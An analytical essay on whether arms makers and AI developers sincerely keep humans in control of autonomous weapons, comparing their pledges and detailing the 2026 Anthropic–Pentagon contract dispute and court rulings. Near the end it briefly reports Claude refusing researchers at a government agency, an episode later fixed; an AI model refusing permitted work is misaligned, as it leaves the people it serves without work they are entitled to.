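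The pledge lasted almost seven years. Google had not signed it with a customer or a regulator, so it could end the pledge without anyone's agreement, and only its own staff and the public had standing to object. Employees had forced the company out of Maven, but they did not prevent this change. In the spring of 2026, when Google no longer had a written ban on weapons work, more than 600 employees signed an open letter about its negotiations with the Pentagon, according to a news account that the interviewer read out in the Hoover Institution conversation.

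Google's "appropriate human oversight" is a looser standard than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because no senior officials have to decide whether a particular system's oversight is appropriate before Google sells it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has instead tried to hold its customer to a limit. Early in 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the models for mass surveillance or to power fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk". The limit is narrower than Papperger's, because it allows weapons that a person supervises and software that proposes targets. But Anthropic applied it in a negotiation with its customer and was penalised for doing so, which is better evidence of commitment than a remark at an arms fair.

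OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly afterwards, as did Elon Musk's company xAI. Among these companies' promises, OpenAI's decision to run its models only in data centres comes closest to a technical barrier. It makes it harder to run a model in a weapon that has lost its radio link, but does not stop someone from using a model in a data centre to help choose targets.

### The promises compared

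The table lists the main commitments. Quotation marks indicate a speaker's or company's own words, translated in Papperger's case. Google has since withdrawn the pledge listed for it.

| Firm | Date | Words or substance | Type | What it exempts or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheinmetall | June 2026 | Not "a single system" without a human's final decision | Executive's remark | States no exemption, but StrikeShield acts in milliseconds; finding and identifying targets |
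| Rheinmetall, FV-014 | June 2026 | "constant human-in-the-loop control" | Product description | Flight beyond the 60-kilometre data link; number of drones per operator |
| Anduril | March 2026 | "in the hands of the people" | Executive's remark that leaves limits to government | Whatever the law and the customer's policy allow |
| Quantum Systems | Undated | "Meaningful human control remains crucial" | Sponsored article | Human judgment applies "when needed" |
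| Helsing, HX-2 | December 2024 | Human in or on the loop for critical decisions | Product description | Attacks that a person supervises but does not approve |
| Shield AI | 2024 | The United States will not adopt fully autonomous weapons | Executive's forecast | Places no limit on the company |
| Lockheed Martin | Since the principles of 2020 | Follows the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Published principle, set by the customer | Attacks without individual approval |
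| Google | 2018 to February 2025 | No weapons that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Published principle, withdrawn | Other military work |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request" | Limit on use, asserted in contract talks | Supervised weapons; target proposals |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | No use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons; models run only in data centres | Limit on use, with a technical measure | High-stakes decisions where no law or policy requires human control |

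Nearly all the weapon makers' promises in the table are remarks and product descriptions, while the AI companies have relied more on limits on use. One reason may be that a weapon maker can build human approval into its product, so it has less need to restrict the customer by contract. If so, the most informative thing it could publish would be a technical specification, such as what the FV-014 does if its link fails after the operator approves a target.

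## The reasons developers give for keeping a human in control

A company's promise to keep a person in control is likely to last only as long as the reason behind it. Developers give five main reasons: the machines are too unreliable, somebody must answer for a death, a machine shouldn't decide to kill, a company has no right to settle the matter, and autonomy could be bad for business. Executives often treat these as one reason, but they support different promises. For example, a company could sell an autonomous drone that passed the right tests if its concern was reliability, but not if it believed machines shouldn't decide to kill.

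### Reliability

When Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon's terms, he wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He argued that Anthropic should not supply its current models for this use because a weapon that picks its own targets will meet situations nobody prepared it for, current models can't be trusted in such situations, and a supplier shouldn't knowingly sell a product that endangers soldiers and civilians.

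In *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, Shah (2026) reports that a source close to the company called this a product-safety judgment and said Anthropic wasn't accusing the Pentagon of planning such weapons. The source feared that unpredictable behaviour could lead to friendly fire, failed missions or unintended escalation.

The German drone company Quantum Systems makes a similar argument based on the war in Ukraine. Its sponsored article, produced by Business Reporter, says that lost GPS signals, broken links and outdated data are normal there. The article says fully autonomous systems may do well in controlled settings, but the risk of failure "increases sharply" when circumstances change. Michigan Public (2024) reported that people working closely with Ukraine's military thought many new weapons had not performed as advertised. Those sources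 were unnamed and spoke more than two years ago, so their accounts don't show how well current weapons work.

This reason applies only until the systems improve, a limitation Amodei accepts. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His argument therefore supports delaying their use, but he did not say what test result would end the delay.

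David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, once held such an objection. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he recalls chairing a commission in 2014 that thought it impossible to program autonomous weapons for ground operations consistent with the Geneva Conventions. By June 2026 he had changed his mind. The Russian news site Mail.ru, summarising his interview with the *Guardian*, reports that he now thinks AI could give weapons a moral framework for telling fighters from civilians, under some form of human control. His change of mind doesn't show that such weapons are reliable, but people who object only on grounds of reliability should expect to be asked whether their objection still holds.

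Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, doubts that better technology will remove the problem in ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a war zone, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks telling these apart takes judgment about intent, which more data won't supply. He may be right, but it's hard to prove that no future system could make that judgment, and soldiers get such cases wrong too.

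People also err, as Ramos did in Afghanistan. A fair test would compare the machine with a tired platoon leader rather than a perfect one. The result would also depend on where the machine is used. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where forces use these weapons but can't justify a blanket conclusion about them. A drone that is too unreliable for a city might be acceptable in an empty desert.

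But a lower average error rate would not by itself show that human control is unnecessary, because software errors can share a cause. In a 2024 interview, Quantum's founder, Florian Seibel, described an algorithm that was "99.9% sure" it had found a Russian tank. He said other clues, such as the tank's direction and whether it had just fired, would make the decision "basically 100%" certain (Sifted's *VCs 'all have this FOMO now'* (2024)). But extra clues don't help if they all fail together, as Ramos's three sources apparently did. A platoon leader's mistake also usually affects one engagement, while a thousand drones running the same software could all repeat a mistake until somebody corrected it.

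### Responsibility

Quantum's article also says that final responsibility stays with humans when machines make life-or-death decisions. *The future of unmanned systems* (2026), a press release for the article from Business Reporter, attributes the article's views to Vito Tomasi, who runs Quantum's British arm. The release also says that judgments about the law of war "cannot be delegated to code alone".

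The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument nearly twenty years earlier. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reasons as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. If a weapon truly chooses its own targets, neither its programmers, nor the commander who sent it, nor the weapon itself can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
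3. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Philosophers call the problem in the second premise the responsibility gap. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen. And if the system learns from experience, it may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

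It is more natural to hold the commander responsible, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair when a weapon is merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon also selects the target, which a gunner does when firing a shell. The more of that choice is left to the machine, the less fair it is to punish an officer for it.

Sparrow argues that we could punish the machine itself only if it could suffer in a way we would take seriously. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person whose destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would not spare anyone.

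In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that it is incoherent to describe a machine as making genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. In *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us".

The case of child soldiers in Sparrow's paper is a partial answer. Children choose whom to shoot and their commanders don't fully control them, yet we don't hold the children fully responsible. So an agent can make decisions without being fully responsible for them, though this doesn't settle whether any machine is such an agent.

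Commanders seem to remain answerable for the drones that companies sell now, even by Sparrow's reasoning. He regards the autonomous weapons of his day as similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that matches radar signals to a list has no aims of its own, and the commander who sends it to hunt radar trucks chose to accept its errors. For more advanced weapons, a senior officer could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. Sparrow would object that this might still punish someone for what they could not control, but an officer who volunteers has less cause to complain than one who is blamed afterwards.

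A more practical gap remains when one person knows a weapon's limits and another is accountable for its use, like the engineer and the commander in the earlier example of the family beside the radar truck. A court could hold someone accountable for the deaths, but only someone who had not been in a position to prevent them.

Putting a human in the loop doesn't necessarily close this gap. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who see icons that an AI has marked as friend or foe, and asks whether a pilot is responsible for a strike based on a wrong icon. Similarly, if the label is wrong, the operator who approves a dot after twenty seconds may take the blame for an error she had no way to spot. By promising a human in the loop, a company may be moving responsibility from its own engineers to its customer's most junior staff.

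### Morality

Papperger, Rheinmetall's chief executive, presented his promise that a human would make the final decision as a matter of ethics. But in the German report of his interview on the news site STOL, he doesn't explain why leaving the decision to a machine would be unethical.

One reason is the dignity argument, which holds that killing someone in war can be justified only if a person recognises the victim as a human being and decides to take their life. A machine compares sensor readings with a target profile, without recognising anyone as a human being. On this view, using a machine to make that decision wrongs the people killed, even if they are enemy soldiers who are lawful targets.

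Sparrow comes close to this when he writes that we owe our enemies at least someone who accepts responsibility for their deaths, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". Ramos objects that computers reduce people to patterns of pixels. In FES's *What are the implications of new and emerging technologies*, Ryan Gariepy, who makes robots, calls a civilian facing "a faceless military machine" the ultimate example of a hostile encounter between people and robots. His point is partly about whether the public will accept such machines, which is a separate question from whether using them is wrong.

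The dignity argument is hard to reconcile with accepting ordinary weapons, because gunners who shell a hillside don't recognise the people on it either. Both the shelling and the use of a drone begin with a human decision, so anyone who condemns only the drone has to explain why shelling shows more respect. Sparrow applies his own principle to some older weapons too. He argues that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. The dignity argument would also rule out nominal approval, since an operator who sees only a dot doesn't recognise anyone.

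The best-known case on the other side comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, which a robot need not have. A robot also doesn't have to protect itself, so it could wait for certainty before firing, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin presented this as a research goal, not a description of existing weapons. If he is right, insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths. If soldiers on a given kind of mission would kill 100 civilians and machines would kill 60, a defender of the dignity argument would have to explain why the manner of killing matters more than 40 extra deaths, which gets harder as the number grows.

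However, most of the benefit Arkin describes doesn't require removing the person. Suppose a machine and a human operator would each wrongly clear 5 out of 100 civilian vehicles for attack. If an attack needs both to agree and their mistakes are unrelated, they would wrongly clear only 1 vehicle in 400. Their mistakes probably are related because of automation bias. But even an operator who approved every attack the machine cleared would leave the rate at 5 in 100, the same as for the machine alone.

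Requiring both the operator and the machine to approve each target would also prevent some lawful attacks. If each correctly approved 90% of lawful targets, and their errors were independent, both would approve only 81%. Some targets would also escape while the operator was deciding. Arkin's argument is therefore most persuasive where the operator has no time to decide or cannot communicate with the weapon. In other cases, an army could use the machine as an extra check on the operator's decisions.

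### Palmer Luckey's argument about less discriminating weapons

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, rejects the idea that keeping AI out of firing decisions is the more ethical choice. In the question session after his TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (Luckey, 2025), he said there was "no moral high ground" in refusing to use AI if that left mines unable to distinguish a school bus full of children from Russian armour, and he called such a refusal "an abdication of responsibility". He made the same argument in a *60 Minutes* interview, where he said, "It's a question between smart weapons and dumb weapons" (CBS News, *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*).

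He assumes that armies will use some weapon either way, and that the one better at telling targets apart will kill fewer civilians. He concludes that refusing the better one has no moral advantage. He adds that weapons, from pit traps to radar-homing missiles, have long acted without a person's final command, and that it is therefore too late to keep autonomy out of war.

This argument is a good one in the case of mines, because a mine already attacks without human approval. Adding a sensor that recognises a school bus takes no decision away from anyone. The main risk is that an army might lay more mines, or lay them closer to villages, because it trusts the sensor.

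Luckey's argument doesn't apply easily to a drone that a person currently controls, because the drone could recognise the bus and still wait for approval. He has shown why a weapon should be able to tell targets apart, but not why it should then fire by itself. Older weapons are also a doubtful standard for judging new ones. If Sparrow is right that mines are wrong partly because nobody decides who dies, a mine that could tell targets apart would still have that fault.

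Luckey also argues against having people control every weapon remotely. He says that future wars will involve too many machines to have one person for each, and that an enemy can defeat a remotely controlled weapon by jamming it. These are serious reasons, but they concern winning, so they would support autonomy even if it made a weapon worse at sparing civilians.

He also told CBS News that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets an operator intervene. An operator can't use the switch while out of contact with the machine, and Anduril's uncrewed submarine, the Dive XL, could be out of contact for months.

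### Legitimacy

Papperger argues on grounds of legitimacy that an ethics council or the UN, not companies, should set the limits on AI weapons. StratPost reports that he compared such rules to those for nuclear weapons.

A rule about who may kill affects people in many countries who didn't elect Rheinmetall's board, so it's reasonable to think a company lacks the authority to set one. But it doesn't follow that a human should stay in control, because Rheinmetall would have no more right to require a human than to leave one out. Papperger needs a further premise, perhaps that suppliers should avoid irreversible harm until someone with authority decides. That is plausible, since a later UN ban couldn't undo any deaths, but it is a moral judgment of the kind he said companies couldn't settle.

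Other developers start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion. According to Fortune (2026), Luckey believes technology companies should follow an administration's foreign policy decisions whoever is in the White House. Seibel told Sifted that it wasn't for Quantum, or for Stark, the weapons company he founded in 2024, to decide "what is right or wrong", and that politicians had to agree on rules. By this reasoning, suppliers should provide less human control if a government wants less.

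Some governments may soon want weapons that can choose targets without a human. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. The British armed forces minister, Al Carns, has said that it must be possible to take the human out when necessary, according to Mail.ru's summary. Papperger may have been right when he said in June that his NATO customers didn't want this, since a government can consider a change without making it, but their position could soon change.

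Amodei accepts much of the case for deferring to the government. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it may choose its own contractors. He still refused two uses of Anthropic's models. These positions are consistent if deciding what an army does is different from deciding what to sell it, since a company that declines a sale leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. That defence is weaker when only a few companies can supply a technology, because if all of them refused, unelected executives would in effect have a veto.

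An elected government's approval carries less moral weight, and so justifies less deference, for a weapon used abroad than for a tax at home. Voters can remove a government that uses drones badly, but the people living under the drones usually can't vote in its elections.

### Commercial interest

A company may also keep a person in control for financial reasons. If selling an autonomous weapon would lose the company more through lawsuits, staff departures, and lost investment and orders than it would earn, a sensible company wouldn't sell one. This reasoning is sound, but it stops supporting human control if the expected earnings come to exceed those losses.

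Liability is probably a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because American law gives military contractors considerable protection. A TechRadar journalist suggests that a developer would likely be held responsible if its model made something up while in charge of a weapon. But under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, contractors can defeat many claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Warning the Pentagon that a model is unreliable may therefore protect the developer legally, as well as being ethical. A company that designs a weapon before the government asks for it, as Anduril does, might find it harder to show that officials approved the details.

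A good reputation helps a company recruit staff and win customers. Google's employees forced it out of Project Maven, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) notes that staff at Microsoft and Unity have also expressed concern about military work. Pressure from employees is likely to be weaker at a company like Rheinmetall, whose staff knew it made weapons when they joined.

Investors can impose firmer limits, as Quantum found. Seibel told Sifted that the German government had asked whether it could attach weapons to Quantum's surveillance drones. The board considered it and commissioned legal papers to look for a "backdoor". But some of Quantum's venture capital funds had agreed with their own backers not to invest in weapons, so Quantum refused. Seibel then founded Stark to build strike drones, with money from existing and new investors. He agreed not to keep an active role at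 Stark, which could not use Quantum's technology.

The investors' rule kept weapons off Quantum's drones but did not keep Quantum out of strikes. In August 2025, Quantum and Stark said they had tested Quantum's reconnaissance drones together with attack drones in Ukraine (Table.Media's *Drone manufacturer Quantum Systems and Stark present new defense system* (2025)). Resilience Media reports that Stark has since won a German military contract that could be worth billions. The rule also applied to weapons in general and did not distinguish drones that wait for approval from those that don't, so it is poor evidence that investors will protect human control in particular.

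Export licences could have a similar effect, because a government can stop a weapon from leaving the country. But Papperger, Amodei and Seibel did not mention licences in these statements, so the influence of licences is a guess.

Customers' own rules are probably the strongest commercial reason for keeping a human in control, and the least stable. Papperger loses little business by promising that a human will make the final decision, as long as his customers demand it. But they also pay for speed. At the fair where he gave his interview, Rheinmetall (2026) was promoting a network for finding and striking targets that "minimizes response times" from the first signal to the impact. The buyer decides whether faster data handling gives the operator longer to study a target or lets the army strike sooner without giving her any extra time.

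### Which reasons would survive a perfectly reliable weapon

Suppose a company built a drone that never mistook a bus for a radar truck and never made an unlawful attack. The table shows what part of each reason for keeping a human in control would still apply, and how a company that sincerely held that reason might behave before such a drone existed.

| Reason | With a perfectly reliable weapon | Conduct that would fit the reason |
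|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Lapses | Publishing the test that would end the objection, and helping to run it |
| Responsibility | Mostly lapses | Stating which errors the company itself will answer for |
| Morality | The dignity argument survives; concern about civilian harm lapses | Refusing to build an autonomous mode for attacking people, at any price |
| Legitimacy | Survives, but can favour more or less human control | Supporting binding rules and obeying unwelcome ones |
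| Commercial interest | Fear of lawsuits mostly lapses; objections from staff, investors and customers may not | Changing course when the market does |

Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap because a commander can't control what the machine will choose. If a drone always chose as its commander would have, she could fairly be held responsible for the result. But a drone that obeyed the law perfectly could still choose for itself which of fifty lawful targets to destroy. Part of Sparrow's objection would then still apply, because nobody would have decided that those particular people should die.

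Only the dignity argument clearly requires a human decision however good the machines become, and it is the reason developers explain least. Amodei presents his objection as temporary. Papperger's sounds permanent, but he told dpa that things would become difficult if an enemy army left the final decision to AI. That wouldn't make a machine any more able to respect the people it killed, so a company that believed in the dignity argument would have to say what it would do if an enemy took that step.

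A developer's willingness to accept a loss suggests that it believes its stated reason. Anthropic's refusal put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Shah, but this isn't conclusive because a refusal can also attract staff and customers. Conduct that fits the stated reason and would make little sense otherwise is better evidence. Amodei offered to help make autonomous weapons reliable, which fits a worry about reliability but would be strange coming from someone who thought that machines should never kill.

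Consistency over time is also informative. In 2022, Luckey told an audience in Sydney that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop", according to UTS. At TED in 2025, he said, "I love killer robots," and dismissed the rule that a robot should never pull the trigger. The kill switch he described to CBS News puts a human on the loop at most. He may have changed his mind, but a customer who relied on the 2022 promise would have been wrong within three years.

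Quantum's record is harder to judge. Its 2026 article calls the vision of fully autonomous defence a "dangerous misconception". But in 2024 its founder, Seibel, told Politico that drones would have to identify targets for themselves, classify them as friend or foe and "hit them" (reported in DroneXL, 2024). He was talking about his plans for another company, Stark, and he told Sifted that a person might still take part in the decision. Although the two statements come from different people and concern different companies, they make it hard to treat the article as the settled belief of the people behind Quantum.

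A promise can be useful even if it is insincere, since the funds' agreements kept weapons off Quantum's drones regardless of what its board believed. Sincerity matters once keeping the promise costs money. That could happen to Rheinmetall if Britain or another NATO customer drops its own requirement for human control and asks for a drone that chooses its targets. Rheinmetall's response would be much better evidence of its sincerity than Papperger's interview.

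## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms

Anthropic has already faced a choice like one Rheinmetall may face. In February 2026 the Pentagon told the company to drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to exclude it from federal business. The lawsuits that followed made much of the negotiation public, so this is the best-documented test so far of whether a supplier can hold a military to limits on how it uses a product.

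### How the negotiation broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits, sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides dispute few of the facts in it. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

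These limits didn't seem to trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

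In an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request a general rule, telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid anything the law permits. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the clause would let the Pentagon put Claude in any that had passed senior review or received a waiver.

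Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the department cannot do without it.

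Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

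OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

The paperwork against Anthropic came after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

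The department found other suppliers quickly. In May it signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, as DW reported. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* counts eight because it includes Oracle. The announcement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". In September the Pentagon said that 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic. That is the department's own figure, and it doesn't measure how well the replacements do the work.

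### The Pentagon's case

In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic was trying to prevent: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a vendor setting the limit. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives".

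There is also a practical argument against company-set limits that doesn't depend on any view about democracy. Contract terms can be unclear in borderline cases, and somebody has to interpret them. Suppose a drone swarm loses its radio link halfway to a target that an officer has approved. Lawyers could reasonably debate whether this has become "lethal autonomous warfare", but a commander can't wait for a company's answer. If eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, officers would also need to know which company's model they were using.

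Michael said that this had nearly happened. In a court declaration, he recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the limits themselves. An offer to make exceptions is also a concession of sorts. But if officers needed an exception during an attack, they would still need someone at Anthropic to answer the phone and agree.

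In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a vendor that becomes essential to military missions and then "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is the Pentagon's best point, because an armed force that builds its planning around one model can't easily replace it in a week.

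### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that its models were not reliable enough. On surveillance, however, Amodei told Michael that AI makes new kinds possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would not prevent the harm he was worried about.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to autonomous weapons, because the main American rule on them is a directive that the Pentagon itself can waive or rewrite. A clause allowing any lawful use therefore lets the Pentagon set most of its own limits. Hegseth's argument that law should take precedence over company policy is weaker because Congress has not passed a law on the subject.

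Anthropic could also argue that it was asking for very little. Its limits had applied for two years, and it said government customers had given Claude only positive feedback. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have lost Anthropic the sale, and a company that wanted a veto would not have offered that.

Even if the Pentagon wanted neither of the forbidden uses, officials could object that the clause would give Anthropic a right to interpret it and lead other suppliers to ask for clauses too. Anthropic could reply that, without the clause, officials would be free to change their minds. Later events support Anthropic's argument on weapons, since by April the Pentagon had revised its targeting manual to suggest that future wars might require "completely autonomous systems".

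### Two designations and two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

The California case concerned section 3252, a procurement law about the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond, and gone beyond what the law allowed. The evidence included Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

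Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

The Washington case, heard by the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). On 8 April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered it. They weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one, according to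 Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a bad motive was required. The majority also accepted that Anthropic couldn't change a model after delivery, but reasoned that the way it trains Claude could still constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

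The two courts read some of the same evidence differently. Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Lin's order describes what appear to be the same two episodes. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking with another contractor had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. On her account, neither episode gives much reason to expect problems in a war.

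The courts also disagree about motive. The appeals court found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by another law firm. Michael's memo gives some support to both courts. He wrote that the risk first rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, which fits the appeals court's version. But he also listed the company's behaviour in the press as a reason, so "no causal connection" seems too strong.

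As of early December 2026, the section 3252 designation is void, and Lin's permanent injunction blocks agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The FASCSA designation still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and tell its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. According to Mondaq, contractors need not act until a contracting officer instructs them in writing.

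Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

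Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She protected the company's right to argue for limits without punishment, but that right does not require the customer to accept them.

### What each company's limits would forbid

Anthropic had two limits, and OpenAI has three. An OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that nobody may use the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for "mass domestic surveillance" or for "high-stakes automated decisions". The table shows how each company's wording applies to some possible uses if OpenAI's statement is taken at face value and "autonomous weapon system" has its meaning in US policy.

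| Use of the model | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Directing a weapon that selects and attacks people with nobody supervising | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Directing an autonomous weapon while a person watches and can stop it | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Directing an autonomous jammer that disables only equipment | Allowed, since it isn't lethal | Forbidden |
| Proposing targets for an officer to approve | Allowed | Probably allowed |
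| Mass surveillance of Americans in the United States | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Mass surveillance of Americans living abroad | Forbidden | Unclear, since it isn't domestic |
| Deciding without a person whom to detain | Neither limit covers it | Forbidden |

On this reading, OpenAI's limits are stricter than Anthropic's in several respects. It would be strange for the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic over two limits and accept three from OpenAI on the same day.

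The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's contract is less restrictive than its spokesman suggested. The language that Transformer quoted applies only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. If that condition covers weapons as well as other high-stakes decisions, the first three rows of the table depend on Pentagon policy. OpenAI would then forbid only what the Pentagon already forbids itself, and the clause would be compatible with "any lawful use". Anthropic's limit had no such condition, so it would have still applied if the Pentagon changed its rules.

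Another possibility is that by 27 February the dispute was no longer mainly about wording. Michael's email of 4 March suggests he still thought he could agree on a text with Anthropic, and Lin concluded that officials would probably have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". As a competitor, he was not a neutral judge, and it is not possible to tell from the published contract records whether he was right.

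### What the contract records show

The Intercept published its account of those records on 8 September, after suing for them under the Freedom of Information Act. It obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February includes a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The heading could refer to OpenAI monitoring how the Pentagon uses its models, officers checking the models' output, or something more routine. The section is therefore weak support for OpenAI's claim that its signed agreement reflects its limits.

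The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google or xAI. That doesn't show that those companies accepted weaker terms, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. According to Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026), one of the companies that signed in May said that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Pentagon may therefore still accept some contract language on human oversight.

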